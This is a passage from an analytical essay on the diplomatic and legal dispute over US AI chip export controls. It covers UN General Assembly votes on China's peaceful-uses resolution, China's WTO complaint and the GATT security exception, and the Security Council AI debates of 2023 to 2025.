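The sentence about coercive measures had less support. In a separate vote in 2024, the committee kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on that sentence and then voted for the whole text. So did Iran, although it is under heavier American sanctions than almost any other country. India voted against the sentence and abstained on the whole text. It was a target of nuclear export controls for decades and now belongs to several supplier groups, which may explain why it did not side fully with either camp.

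In November 2026 the United States introduced a new chip licence requirement for five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. All five had voted for the resolution two years earlier. Nothing suggests that their votes were connected to the requirement, but it gives their governments a more direct interest in what counts as an undue restriction.

### The reasons governments gave

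China wanted the Assembly to adopt the first version without a vote. The Chinese delegate called the request for a recorded vote unconstructive and said that China had considered and incorporated all the suggestions it received, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 8 Drafts, Continuing Action Phase*. The American delegate said that China had made no changes to the draft since first circulating it. Slovenia, speaking for the EU, complained that China had consulted only some member states.

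The next day, China's delegate noted that the United States had called for votes against the Chinese draft, and said China would vote against an American draft on compliance with disarmament treaties. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1* records that only North Korea and Iran joined China in voting against the American draft, while 166 states voted for it.

The United States argued that the Chinese draft gave no protection against the dangers of technology and would weaken the control regimes that limit the spread of weapons. The EU objected that the draft set peaceful uses against export controls. In its view, the controls make peaceful trade possible, because suppliers are more willing to sell goods when they can check where those goods go. The British delegate added that each state has the sovereign right to decide on its exports of sensitive technology.

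Many of the supporters who spoke belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries. Pakistan, which co-sponsored the text, said recovery from the pandemic depended on access to technology. Iran called the existing control regimes selective and discriminatory, and Venezuela spoke of an inalienable right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes. In 2022 Egypt said it gave high priority to the right to peaceful uses and wanted export controls to be transparent and open to participation by all states.

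Others voted for the draft without accepting that complaint. Singapore, whose port and chip trade depend on the trust of Western suppliers, explained in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021) that the text was "compatible with existing international arrangements for non-proliferation". Indonesia said that it belonged to no control regime and would not judge the regimes prematurely. The Philippines abstained, then told the committee that export controls must not unduly restrict trade and that they do not. The 102 votes in 2024 are therefore good evidence that many states want a say in export controls, but weaker evidence that they think the American controls are wrong.

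The Secretary-General's report, which the first resolution had requested, did not settle the dispute, because it was a collection of what governments had chosen to submit and each side could find support for its own view in it. In the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*, the American delegate says his delegation read every country's contribution and found no example of a control that had hampered a country's development. The EU drew the same conclusion. China claims in its working paper that the report contains "many specific examples" of undue restrictions.

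China had a better answer to two American statistics. According to the working paper, "a certain country" argues that its controls cover less than one percent of world trade and that it refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. China replies that this one percent is the cutting-edge technology that poor countries most need to catch up. That is a fair point, since a chip or machine tool's importance has little to do with its share of trade. China also claims that most of the refused applications concern developing countries, but gives no numbers.

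New Zealand, which has no large chip industry to protect, rejected the claims that states place undue restrictions on exports and that unilateral coercive measures violate international law. In *United Nations General Assembly*, an explanation of vote on the 2024 draft published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, New Zealand's delegate says that "neither of these claims are true". The second claim is harder to dismiss than this suggests, because lawyers disagree about when economic pressure becomes unlawful, and neither the denial nor the resolution settles that question.

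### What the weapons treaties promise

Most of China's language about peaceful uses comes from three treaties in which states gave up weapons in return for promises about civilian technology.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The parties also "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for these purposes, and have a right to take part in it. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 repeats the promise of exchange for biology and adds that states should avoid hampering each other's economic or technological development.

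Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest in limiting trade restrictions. The parties promise not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and would impede chemical trade for peaceful purposes. They must also review their national rules on trade in chemicals to make them consistent with the convention's aims.

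China's resolution combines these provisions and broadens them. The 2022 and 2024 texts recognise "the inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies "inalienable" to a country's right to run its own civilian nuclear programme, but not to the right to take part in exchange. It also limits both rights to nuclear energy and to states that have joined the treaty, whereas the resolution extends the right to any technology and to every state, including those that never joined any of the treaties. The resolution takes its phrase about restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" from the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits the words that tie it to chemicals.

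The United Kingdom, France and the United States took the narrowest view of these treaties in 2021, in a joint statement about another draft resolution on science and technology. They said that none of the three instruments recognises a right to technologies or sensitive materials. They are right that no party can demand a particular reactor or chemical. But a treaty that gives its parties a right to participate in the fullest possible exchange of equipment plainly gives them some right concerning equipment.

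### Whether the right implies a duty to sell

A right to use a technology does not oblige anyone else to sell it. Under the first part of Article IV, a country may build a power reactor and others have no right to stop it for that reason alone, but that provision does not require an American or French company to supply the reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange places only a loose duty on suppliers, because it sets no quantity, price or deadline and lets each supplier decide what is possible. Article III also limits the right to peaceful technology by barring suppliers from sending nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can check how that state uses it. Supporters of the chip controls could reasonably argue that suppliers should likewise withhold AI chips, because their use is hard to check.

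The treaties do support a more modest duty to refuse exports only for reasons connected with the danger. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government could deny a vaccine factory a fermenter because it feared a biological weapon. Denying the fermenter to protect its own vaccine makers would be hard to reconcile with Article X. China comes close to this position in its working paper, where it accepts that states may impose necessary controls and asks them to explain any tightening.

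By that standard, the American concern about nuclear weapons design or missiles would justify refusing chips to buyers connected with that work, and perhaps to other buyers if officials could not tell the two groups apart. The American wish to keep as large a lead as possible over China would not be enough to justify a refusal. However, this is an argument by analogy. No treaty on AI contains such a duty, and the General Assembly cannot create one by recommendation.

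Repeated resolutions can sometimes help show that states regard a rule as binding custom. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice gave limited weight to Assembly resolutions that had passed with many negative votes and abstentions. China's resolution has the same weakness, because most of the states that make and control advanced technology have voted against it every time, and a duty to supply that technology would fall on them.

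### The WTO complaint against the chip controls

China could make a more precise legal case at the WTO, whose members have accepted binding rules on trade in ordinary goods, including chips. On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations with the United States over controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (case DS615). The Chinese commerce ministry called the step a "necessary way to address our concerns" and said the controls endangered global supply chains, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

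The claims rest mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. Under Article I, a member that gives one country's trade an advantage must give it to every other member. A US rule that requires a licence to sell a chip to Shanghai but not to Paris discriminates on its face. Article XI forbids most bans and licensing restrictions on exports. Article X requires members to publish their trade rules and administer them fairly, which matters because Washington has sometimes imposed licence requirements by letter to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's H20. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a case page kept by the Office of the US Trade Representative, shows that China also invoked the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property.

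The WTO has enforced its ban on export restrictions, including against China, which lost a case in 2014 over its limits on rare earth exports. The United States would struggle to argue that a presumption of denial is not a restriction, so its defence depends on the security exception.

Russia asked to join the opening talks, and the United States refused on 9 February 2023. According to the Taipei Times (2023), it cited the invasion of Ukraine and said it did not intend to engage in "business-as-usual activity" with the Russian delegation. The US Trade Representative's office had already said that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

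### Who judges a state's security

GATT Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and then lists three situations:

- the action relates to fissionable materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

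The United States reads the words "which it considers" as applying to the whole list. On this reading, a government decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether there is an emergency or a military buyer, and adjudicators can only note that the government has invoked the article.

A 1949 GATT decision is a precedent for deferring to states on national security. Czechoslovakia had complained that the United States was refusing licences for exports to communist countries. The United States answered that the goods could serve military purposes, and GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. One delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security but should take care not to undermine the agreement. The controls were much like those at issue in DS615, but the vote was a political decision by governments, few of which had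 much sympathy for Czechoslovakia.

The first WTO panel to rule on the exception rejected the American reading in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods in transit to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that a government may judge what is necessary, but that adjudicators decide whether one of the listed situations exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict or a comparable state of crisis or heightened tension, and required only that the measures be a plausible response. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 easily met that definition and the transit ban was a plausible response.

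Three more sets of rulings followed the same approach:

| Ruling | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Saudi Arabia barred a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute a pirate channel that copied its programmes | The panel accepted the first measure, as part of a break in relations, and rejected the second |
| 9 December 2022 | The United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium from most of the world | Panels found that a global glut of metal was no emergency in international relations |
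| 21 December 2022 | The United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry a "China" label | The panel found that tension over Hong Kong was not grave enough |

The Saudi case concerned an almost identical exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. China, which had brought one of the steel cases, filed its complaint about chips three days after winning it. The timing may be a coincidence, but that month's rulings gave China reason to think a panel would hear its complaint.

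None of this bound the United States. In January 2023 it appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and this stopped the WTO from adopting the rulings. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 25 disputes already blocked in the same way at the end of 2022. The United States gives reasons beyond security for refusing to appoint new members. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists US complaints that the body missed deadlines, treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent and added to members' obligations. Several other governments share some of these criticisms.

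### Why there has been no ruling on chips

China has never requested a panel in DS615, and the US Trade Representative's page still lists the dispute as pending. China could have requested one from February 2023, sixty days after it asked for consultations. The United States could only have delayed the panel, because the WTO sets one up at the second request unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to.

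The obvious reason for China not to request a panel is that the United States would appeal any defeat. China, the EU and others have set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. China may also be wary of a ruling in either direction. A panel that narrowed the security exception would help other countries challenge China's own export controls, and one that accepted the American defence would give the chip rules more legitimacy. As long as the complaint remains in consultations, China can avoid both risks and still cite it as evidence that it respects trade law. No Chinese official has given this explanation, but it accounts for the choice better than a belief that consultations are still making progress.

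South Korea used a similar complaint as leverage. During a quarrel over wartime forced labour in 2019, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* records Korea's first request for a panel. The WTO established the panel in July 2020, but Korea withdrew the case in March 2023, when the two governments were repairing relations and Japan was lifting the restrictions. The case could have produced the first modern ruling on export controls for the chip industry.

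If a panel heard DS615, the emergency clause would probably not help the United States much. The Hong Kong panel found that even a serious political conflict involving China did not qualify as an emergency. The clause on supplying a military establishment fits better, though no ruling so far has depended on it. American officials could point to military-civil fusion and the use of advanced computing in Chinese weapons design. They would find it harder to defend a control that also covers hospitals and that the government has partly lifted in return for a share of the proceeds.

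### Whether any rule survives a self-judged exception

The American position is convenient for the United States, but it also has some merit. A panel of three trade specialists in Geneva cannot weigh secret intelligence about Chinese weapons, and a large power is unlikely to give up a policy it considers vital because a panel rules against it. Governments might never have joined the WTO if they had expected its panels to second-guess their defence policy. The United States also argues that a country harmed by a security measure can still seek compensation for lost trade benefits without a ruling that the measure was illegal.

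But if each member alone decides when the exception applies, a government can avoid Article XI's ban on export restrictions by calling any restriction a security measure. The GATT's drafters saw this danger. In 1947 an American delegate explained that the exception had to allow real security measures without letting countries use it as a cover for commercial ones. For decades most governments invoked it sparingly, but that restraint had clearly weakened by 2018, when the United States cited national security to put tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally.

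The panels' test is easier to meet than its critics suggest. A state must show that one of the situations listed in Article XXI exists and that its measure is plausibly connected to it, but the state still decides how much protection it needs. Russia passed the test while it was in open conflict with its neighbour. The measures that failed were metal tariffs, a labelling rule and a refusal to prosecute broadcast pirates, and it is difficult to see how those rulings harmed any country's security. The panels' reading of Article XXI is better than the American one because it leaves room for defence policy and still gives the ban on export restrictions some meaning.

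China's WTO challenge has little practical effect on AI chips for now. A Chinese victory would not compel the United States to issue any export licences. At most, the WTO could authorise China to retaliate with its own trade measures, once an appeals body existed to confirm the ruling. China has been restricting exports to the United States without that authorisation.

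## The Security Council debates of 2023, 2024 and 2025

China had even less chance of a decision against the chip controls in the Security Council than at the WTO, because the United States has a veto there. But Chinese diplomats could complain there about restrictions on technology in front of senior American officials, and they did so at each of the Council's first three formal meetings on AI, in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. The American speakers did not answer the complaint or mention export controls at any of the three.

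The format made it easy for delegates to leave points unanswered, because they read prepared statements in turn and did not have to respond to the previous speaker. In 2023 and 2024 only the fifteen members and a few invited briefers spoke, and each meeting lasted a little over two hours. The 2025 meeting was an open debate, in which UN members without a seat on the Council could also speak. It took three sittings over three days, and the United Nations recordings total about seven hours.

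### July 2023: equal access and "exclusive small clubs"

The United Kingdom called the first meeting, on 18 July 2023, nine months after the first US chip rule. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He suggested possible models including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses research. He warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace". The American controls avoid part of that problem by restricting chips, which are physical goods made in a handful of factories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described another obstacle to agreed norms. He said nobody had standards for testing the most advanced systems, so governments would struggle to hold developers to account.

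According to the UN Security Council's official record, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, made several proposals before raising his complaint. He said states should hold "extensive dialogue", seek consensus and work out guiding principles for AI, with the UN in a "central coordinating role" and developing countries taking a full part. On ethics and safety, he wanted each country to remain free to govern AI according to its own national conditions, and humans to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".

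He next said that developing countries needed equal access to AI products and services to close the gap between North and South. He then accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony" by building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. He also opposed decoupling, the policy of cutting economic ties with a rival.

This order made a Chinese grievance look like one that the whole developing world shared, which in July 2023 it mostly was not. The American chip rule was aimed at China, and Washington did not extend the licence requirement to more than forty other countries until that October. A hospital in Ghana could buy as many A100 chips as it could pay for. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister better explained what held most poor countries back when he told the same meeting that data, computing power, electricity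 and skills were unevenly spread across the world. Zhang's argument fitted these countries better in January 2025, when the tier rule put about 120 of them under a quota.

Poor countries may well need equal access to AI, but it does not follow that any government has to sell it to them, or to China. Zhang did not say where such a duty would come from, or discuss the military reasons the United States had given for its rule. He also did not mention that two weeks earlier China had announced its own licence requirement for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

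The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke right after Zhang and ignored the accusation. He urged every UN member to endorse a voluntary political declaration on military AI that the United States had proposed earlier that year. Under the declaration, states would keep military AI accountable to a human chain of command and reduce unintended bias and accidents. DeLaurentis also said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

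That warning was close to one of the official reasons for the chip controls, since the 2022 rule had cited the Chinese state's surveillance of its own citizens. DeLaurentis did not mention the controls and gave no reason for leaving them out. He was asking other governments to sign a declaration, and he may have avoided defending the controls because that would have reminded them of a measure Washington had adopted without asking anyone.

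### December 2024: Blinken's norms and Fu's "discriminatory barriers"

Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, chaired the second meeting, on 19 December 2024. Security Council Report described it beforehand as one of the signature events of the American presidency of the Council. The United States had tightened its chip controls again earlier that month.

Blinken went further than DeLaurentis. According to the UN Security Council's record, he told members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Neither Zhang in 2023 nor his successor Fu Cong in 2024 asked the Council to enforce anything. The proposal carried little risk for the United States, which could veto any enforcement it disliked, and Blinken had only a month left in office. Still, a permanent member had publicly supported a role for the Council in making and enforcing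 AI rules.

The norms he listed came mostly from outside the UN. American companies had promised to develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had written a code of conduct for developers, and the European Union, the United States and nine other countries had signed a treaty on AI and human rights. Nearly sixty governments had accepted the American guidelines on military AI. From the UN itself he cited two General Assembly resolutions, one of them Chinese, that had passed without a vote. On this basis he said that the United States and its partners had "developed a global consensus on AI". His use of "consensus" was as loose as any in a Chinese speech, because most of the arrangements on his list did not include China and included few developing countries.

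Blinken also talked about access, saying that the United States was helping "communities everywhere" to benefit from AI through training, local data sets and tools for researchers. He did not say that American companies needed a licence to ship advanced chips to many of those communities' countries. He came closest to discussing export controls when he said that nations with leading technology sectors must do more to "prevent AI from being abused". Export controls would be one way to do that, but he did not mention them.

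Fu Cong's speech reads like an answer to Blinken's list. He opposed "imposing on others rules formulated by a small number of countries" and creating cliques that target particular states. On trade, he rejected "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", which he said undermined the right of all countries to use new technologies on an equal footing. He also complained of "small enclaves with high walls", which is probably a translation of the Chinese phrase for Jake Sullivan's small yard and high fence, a slogan Ma Zhaoxu used in more recognisable form in 2025.

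Zhang had called equal access crucial, but Fu called it a right, although no treaty on AI establishes one. Fu also made an economic argument that Zhang had not, saying that such barriers go against the laws of the market and disrupt production and supply chains around the world. This argument is better supported, since the American controls had disrupted the chip trade and companies in allied countries had lost sales. But in using the word "ideological", Fu avoided the main American argument. Washington's objection to Chinese work on missiles and nuclear weapons was not ideological, though its objection to Chinese surveillance perhaps was.

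The two men did agree that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both recalled that Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed this commitment a month earlier. The two presidents had done so in a private meeting in Lima, with no UN body involved.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, was the only speaker at the first two meetings to criticise a specific American export restriction. He said that on 11 December the Bureau of Industry and Security had blacklisted four Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, whose engineers had once beaten a Google team in a facial recognition contest. He contrasted this with the American resolution of March 2024, which called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The contrast was fair, but NtechLab was a poor example, because facial recognition is a common surveillance tool and Blinken had warned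 earlier in the meeting that repressive governments were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. Blinken, who chaired the meeting, did not respond to Nebenzia.

Nebenzia made the blacklisting part of a broader charge that the United States writes rules for others and exempts itself. His strongest evidence was the WTO, which Washington had helped to design and whose work it was now blocking. He was also unusually frank about why Russia favoured the UN, saying that Moscow supported its coordinating role in AI as "a counterweight to the various non-inclusive formats with politicized agendas". Some Russian support for universal rule-making therefore comes from a wish to weaken groups that exclude Russia.

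Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the briefers, proposed that countries set up AI supercomputers in several regions and use them together to train a free model open to everyone. He did not mention that most of the chips for such a project would be American designs under export control. Less than a month later, the tier rule set chip quotas for most of the countries that might have taken part.

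Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual creation of "a new international regulatory body for the physical products" that make up AI. She did not describe how it would work, but the phrase presumably covers chips. It suggests that states would jointly decide how to restrict the hardware, an arrangement that neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed at the Council. No later speaker that day took up the idea.

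### September 2025: what Washington changed and what Beijing kept

By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, Donald Trump was president and had scrapped the tier rule. A month earlier his administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue. South Korea held the Council's presidency and organised the debate. The United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate sometimes garbles names, so its exact wording is less reliable than the official records for 2023 and 2024.

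Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. He argued that countries would prosper with AI through their own freedom and independence, not through bureaucratic management. He dismissed concerns about social equity and existential risk as ideological distractions from progress.

Nine months earlier, Secretary of State Blinken had asked the Council to help enforce AI norms. This was perhaps the sharpest reversal by any government in these debates. The Biden officials had wanted the UN to endorse and spread norms that the United States had largely written with its partners, while Kratsios wanted the UN to withdraw from AI governance. The American position on access to AI also changed, from Blinken's promise of benefits to communities everywhere to Kratsios's offer of American technology to allies and trade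 partners.

Despite their differences, both administrations preferred arrangements that Washington led and other countries could join or decline. Both kept chip controls on China, but their representatives did not mention them in their speeches to the Council. Neither accepted that other states should have a say in who may buy American technology. Blinken's enforceable norms would have covered how states use AI, not how suppliers distribute it.

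Kratsios's objection to centralized control is hard to reconcile with the foreign direct product rule. He could reply that a country exercises its own sovereignty when it controls technology made with its tools, while a UN authority would limit every country's sovereignty. But the rule also binds factories and buyers under other governments.

According to the UN Security Council's record of its 2023 meeting, Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and called the "extraterritorial imposition of norms" unacceptable. Kratsios evidently agreed with him about oversight bodies two years later. Polyanskiy's words about extraterritorial norms would also describe the foreign direct product rule well, although he did not mention it. China does not want a world authority either. It wants the UN to coordinate and, as Zhang said in 2023, each country to be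 free to govern AI in its own way.

China's requests hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Zhang, Fu and Ma all wanted the UN at the centre and a larger say for developing countries, and all three said AI norms should rest on "broad consensus". Each also accused unnamed countries of shutting others out. Ma added that states were overstretching the concept of national security. Zhang had spoken vaguely of "pretexts" and Fu of ideology, but Ma challenged the reason the United States gives for its export controls. The revenue deal of the previous month had made that reason easier to challenge.

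Russia's position was almost as steady. Its delegate repeated Nebenzia's 2024 remark that the experts on autonomous weapons had not even agreed on terminology.

### Other governments in the open debate

Several governments in the open debate discussed who should have the technology. Belarus supported the Chinese complaint most directly. According to the United Nations transcript, its foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, said that the West was trying to exclude other countries from AI to gain a military advantage, and that a new curtain, made of silicon, would divide the West from the rest of the world. He also backed a Chinese plan for a world organisation for AI cooperation.

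Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argued for something much closer to export controls. He warned that Russia might pass its battlefield experience with AI to North Korea or Iran, and called for coordinated action to stop hostile governments from sharing such technology. He admitted that this would be very difficult, because AI is easier to acquire and move than weapons of mass destruction. In the same speech he quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky's demand for global rules on AI in weapons. Ukraine thus treated restricting technology and agreeing on norms as parts of one policy. It supported international rules even though it had voted against China's resolution on peaceful uses the year before.

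The European Union took a similar position with less urgency. António Costa, the president of the European Council, asked for global standards, transparency and ways to hold states accountable, and cited the EU's AI law as an example of the ambition he wanted to see internationally. He did not mention export controls, although the European Commission extended the EU's own control list that same month. Like the United States and China, the EU praised common rules at the UN while tightening its own rules elsewhere.

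Some states asked for more technology from abroad without criticising the countries that withhold it. In the final sitting, Thailand's delegate called for a governance framework under the UN, help with skills and the transfer of technology, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate thought non-binding guidelines on military AI would be a practical first step. Sierra Leone had likewise supported technology transfer in 2024, "on mutually agreed terms". Those terms leave the supplier free to refuse, so Sierra Leone was asking for much less than Fu, who claimed a right to use technology on an equal footing.

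Many governments were most concerned about the use of AI in war and said little about chips. Brazil and Malaysia condemned Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza, which Slovenia had raised in 2024. Guatemala proposed that the Council consider red lines for AI systems that improve themselves, copy themselves without human permission or help people make weapons of mass destruction. This was more specific than anything China or the United States proposed in these debates, and it would have required both countries to limit their own developers, which neither had offered to do.

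### Whether the Council is the right place

Objections to discussing AI in the Security Council began at the first meeting. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, warned members not to "overly securitize the topic" by concentrating the discussion in their chamber. He made the point partly by reading out an opening paragraph that ChatGPT had written. He said AI had developed mostly for civilian purposes, so the Council should be ready to respond to incidents but not treat AI chiefly as a threat. In 2025 Brazil again told the Council that the General Assembly was the right place to make policy on AI.

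França Danese did not mention export controls, but his warning bears on them. A government that withholds technology needs a security reason to satisfy its critics and to invoke the WTO's security exception. The more often states describe AI as a security matter, the easier it is to give such a reason. A developing country that wants AI for its farms and clinics therefore has good reason to keep the main discussion in a body that also deals with development.

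Ghana objected more to the Council's limited membership than to the discussion of AI there. Ghana's delegate, Harold Agyeman, said that writing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider membership of the UN had "an equal stake" in the result. But he also warned that terrorist groups in Africa might already be experimenting with drones and AI, and he wanted governments and industry to keep such technology out of the wrong hands. He suggested that states voluntarily notify each other about their military AI systems and policies.

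Russia's doubts went further. Polyanskiy told the 2023 meeting that the choice of the Council as a venue was "not obvious" and that the link between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial". He said he had put the question to an AI system, and that its answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible uses of AI. He claimed that this answer supported him, but it did not. He wanted experts to study the risks first, and expected their discussion to take years.

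The claim that AI had no clear connection with peace and security has become harder to defend. In December 2024 Slovenia pointed to reports of AI's use in Gaza, and in September 2025 Ukraine described its use by both sides in the war that Russia had started. Russia itself changed its argument in 2024. Nebenzia said that AI was a global issue, too broad for the Council's fifteen members, and that the UN summit held that September had planned new bodies for it without giving the Council a role.

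That second argument is more reasonable, but Russia's choice of alternatives weakens it. Russia prefers to discuss military AI in specialised groups such as the one on autonomous weapons, where it can block a decision. As a permanent member, it can also veto the Council's decisions, but it cannot stop the Council from meeting if any nine members vote to do so, because that is a procedural question. Moving military AI to an expert group would therefore spare Russia public debates that it cannot prevent, while leaving it able to block rules.

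Others thought the Council had useful work to do. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the 2023 meeting in a personal capacity, proposed a Council working group on AI. He expected experts to reach consensus more easily than diplomats. Malta wanted the Council to anticipate threats, and Switzerland wanted it to follow the General Assembly's legal work. Latvia, which was about to join the Council for 2026 and 2027, promised in 2025 to press the subject there as urgent.

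Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the clearest account of how the Security Council and the General Assembly could share the work. He said the Council should look for ways to use AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention, and let states exchange experience to build confidence. It should also prepare for accidents or misunderstandings involving AI that could lead to war, and might have to coordinate the response. He left general policy on military AI to the Assembly's First Committee. This division is sensible because the Council can meet within hours in a crisis, and the Assembly has a broad enough membership to write rules that most countries will accept as fair. It would not give the Council any say over chip exports.

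China did not join Russia and Brazil in questioning whether the Council was the right forum. Zhang pointed out in 2023 that China had brought emerging technologies to the Council's attention at an informal meeting in 2021, and he suggested that the Council study the effects of AI in conflicts. Fu wanted "the United Nations" to be the main channel for AI governance but did not say which part of it. China has little reason to worry about the choice, since it has a veto in the Council and a majority for many of its texts in the Assembly.

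### What the meetings produced

None of the three meetings led to a resolution or a statement by the whole Council. The Swiss-drafted statement of October 2024 came from a separate meeting on science. Members also held informal meetings, known as Arria-formula meetings, which cannot take decisions. Security Council Report mentions one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation.

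Most of the specific proposals went no further than the debates. The Council did not set up Yi Zeng's working group or address Guatemala's red lines in a resolution. Guterres's idea of a new UN body made more progress in the General Assembly, where states settled for a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, neither of which has powers of inspection or enforcement.

In December 2025, three months after the open debate, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued their joint statement on AI. Slovenia held the Council's presidency that month and was about to leave the Council. The four were the only EU members then on the Council, and no other state signed. The states that did not sign included the United Kingdom and South Korea, which had organised two of the three meetings and broadly shared the European view that the Council should deal with AI.

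The four governments were speaking only for themselves, so they did not need anyone else's consent. Even so, the Stimson Center observed that they avoided taking a position on how states should govern AI. A text acceptable to China, Russia and the United States would probably have had even less substance. The statement created no obligations and did nothing to resolve the dispute over access to chips that Zhang had raised in 2023.

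## The AI resolutions adopted by the General Assembly without a vote

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI in seventeen months, all without a vote, while the Security Council debated the subject without agreeing on a text. The United States led the first resolution, in March 2024, and China led the second that July. Costa Rica and Spain steered the negotiations on the third, which created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue in August 2025.

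China and the United States each supported the other's AI resolution in 2024, although the United States was restricting chip sales to China throughout the year. They could do so because neither resolution mentions chips or export controls, and both leave out military AI.

### What the texts promise

The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265, 2024), mostly concerns the management of AI. In it, the General Assembly encourages governments to promote risk assessments, data protection, human oversight and labels on AI-generated content. The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa as well as most American allies. China joined later, and by the day of adoption more than 120 other states backed the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial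 intelligence*.

The Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, 2024), is shorter and deals mainly with help for developing countries. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website.

The third resolution (79/325), the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up the two new bodies and lists topics for them. On the points that matter most for the dispute over export controls, the three texts compare as follows:

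| Subject | March 2024, US-led | July 2024, China-led | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" of AI | "equitable and inclusive access to the benefits" of AI | "facilitate access to artificial intelligence applications" |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "on mutually agreed terms" | not mentioned |
| Business environment | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" | not mentioned |
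| Computing power | help developing countries "harness data and compute resources" | not mentioned | "build capacity in high-performance computing" |

The phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which Sierra Leone also used in the Security Council, leaves suppliers free to refuse. States had been more generous in the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015, committing to promote the transfer of environmentally sound technology "on favourable terms". China did not get that wording into its own resolution on AI.

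Both 2024 texts promise access to the benefits of AI. This promise is just as easy to keep, because a clinic in Zambia can benefit from a model that runs on chips in Virginia. A supplier can therefore support equitable access and still decide who owns the hardware. Oddly, of the two, only the American text mentions computing power, which is what the American controls deny to China.

### A clause that both sides could use

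Chinese officials have emphasised the sentence about a non-discriminatory business environment more than any other. The wording had already appeared in the American resolution, as Russia's ambassador reminded the Security Council in December 2024. The United States may have included it with Chinese markets in mind, since it has long complained that China favours its own companies.

China applied the same words to American policy on the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution. Fu Cong criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he said China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and called on the United States to lift them.

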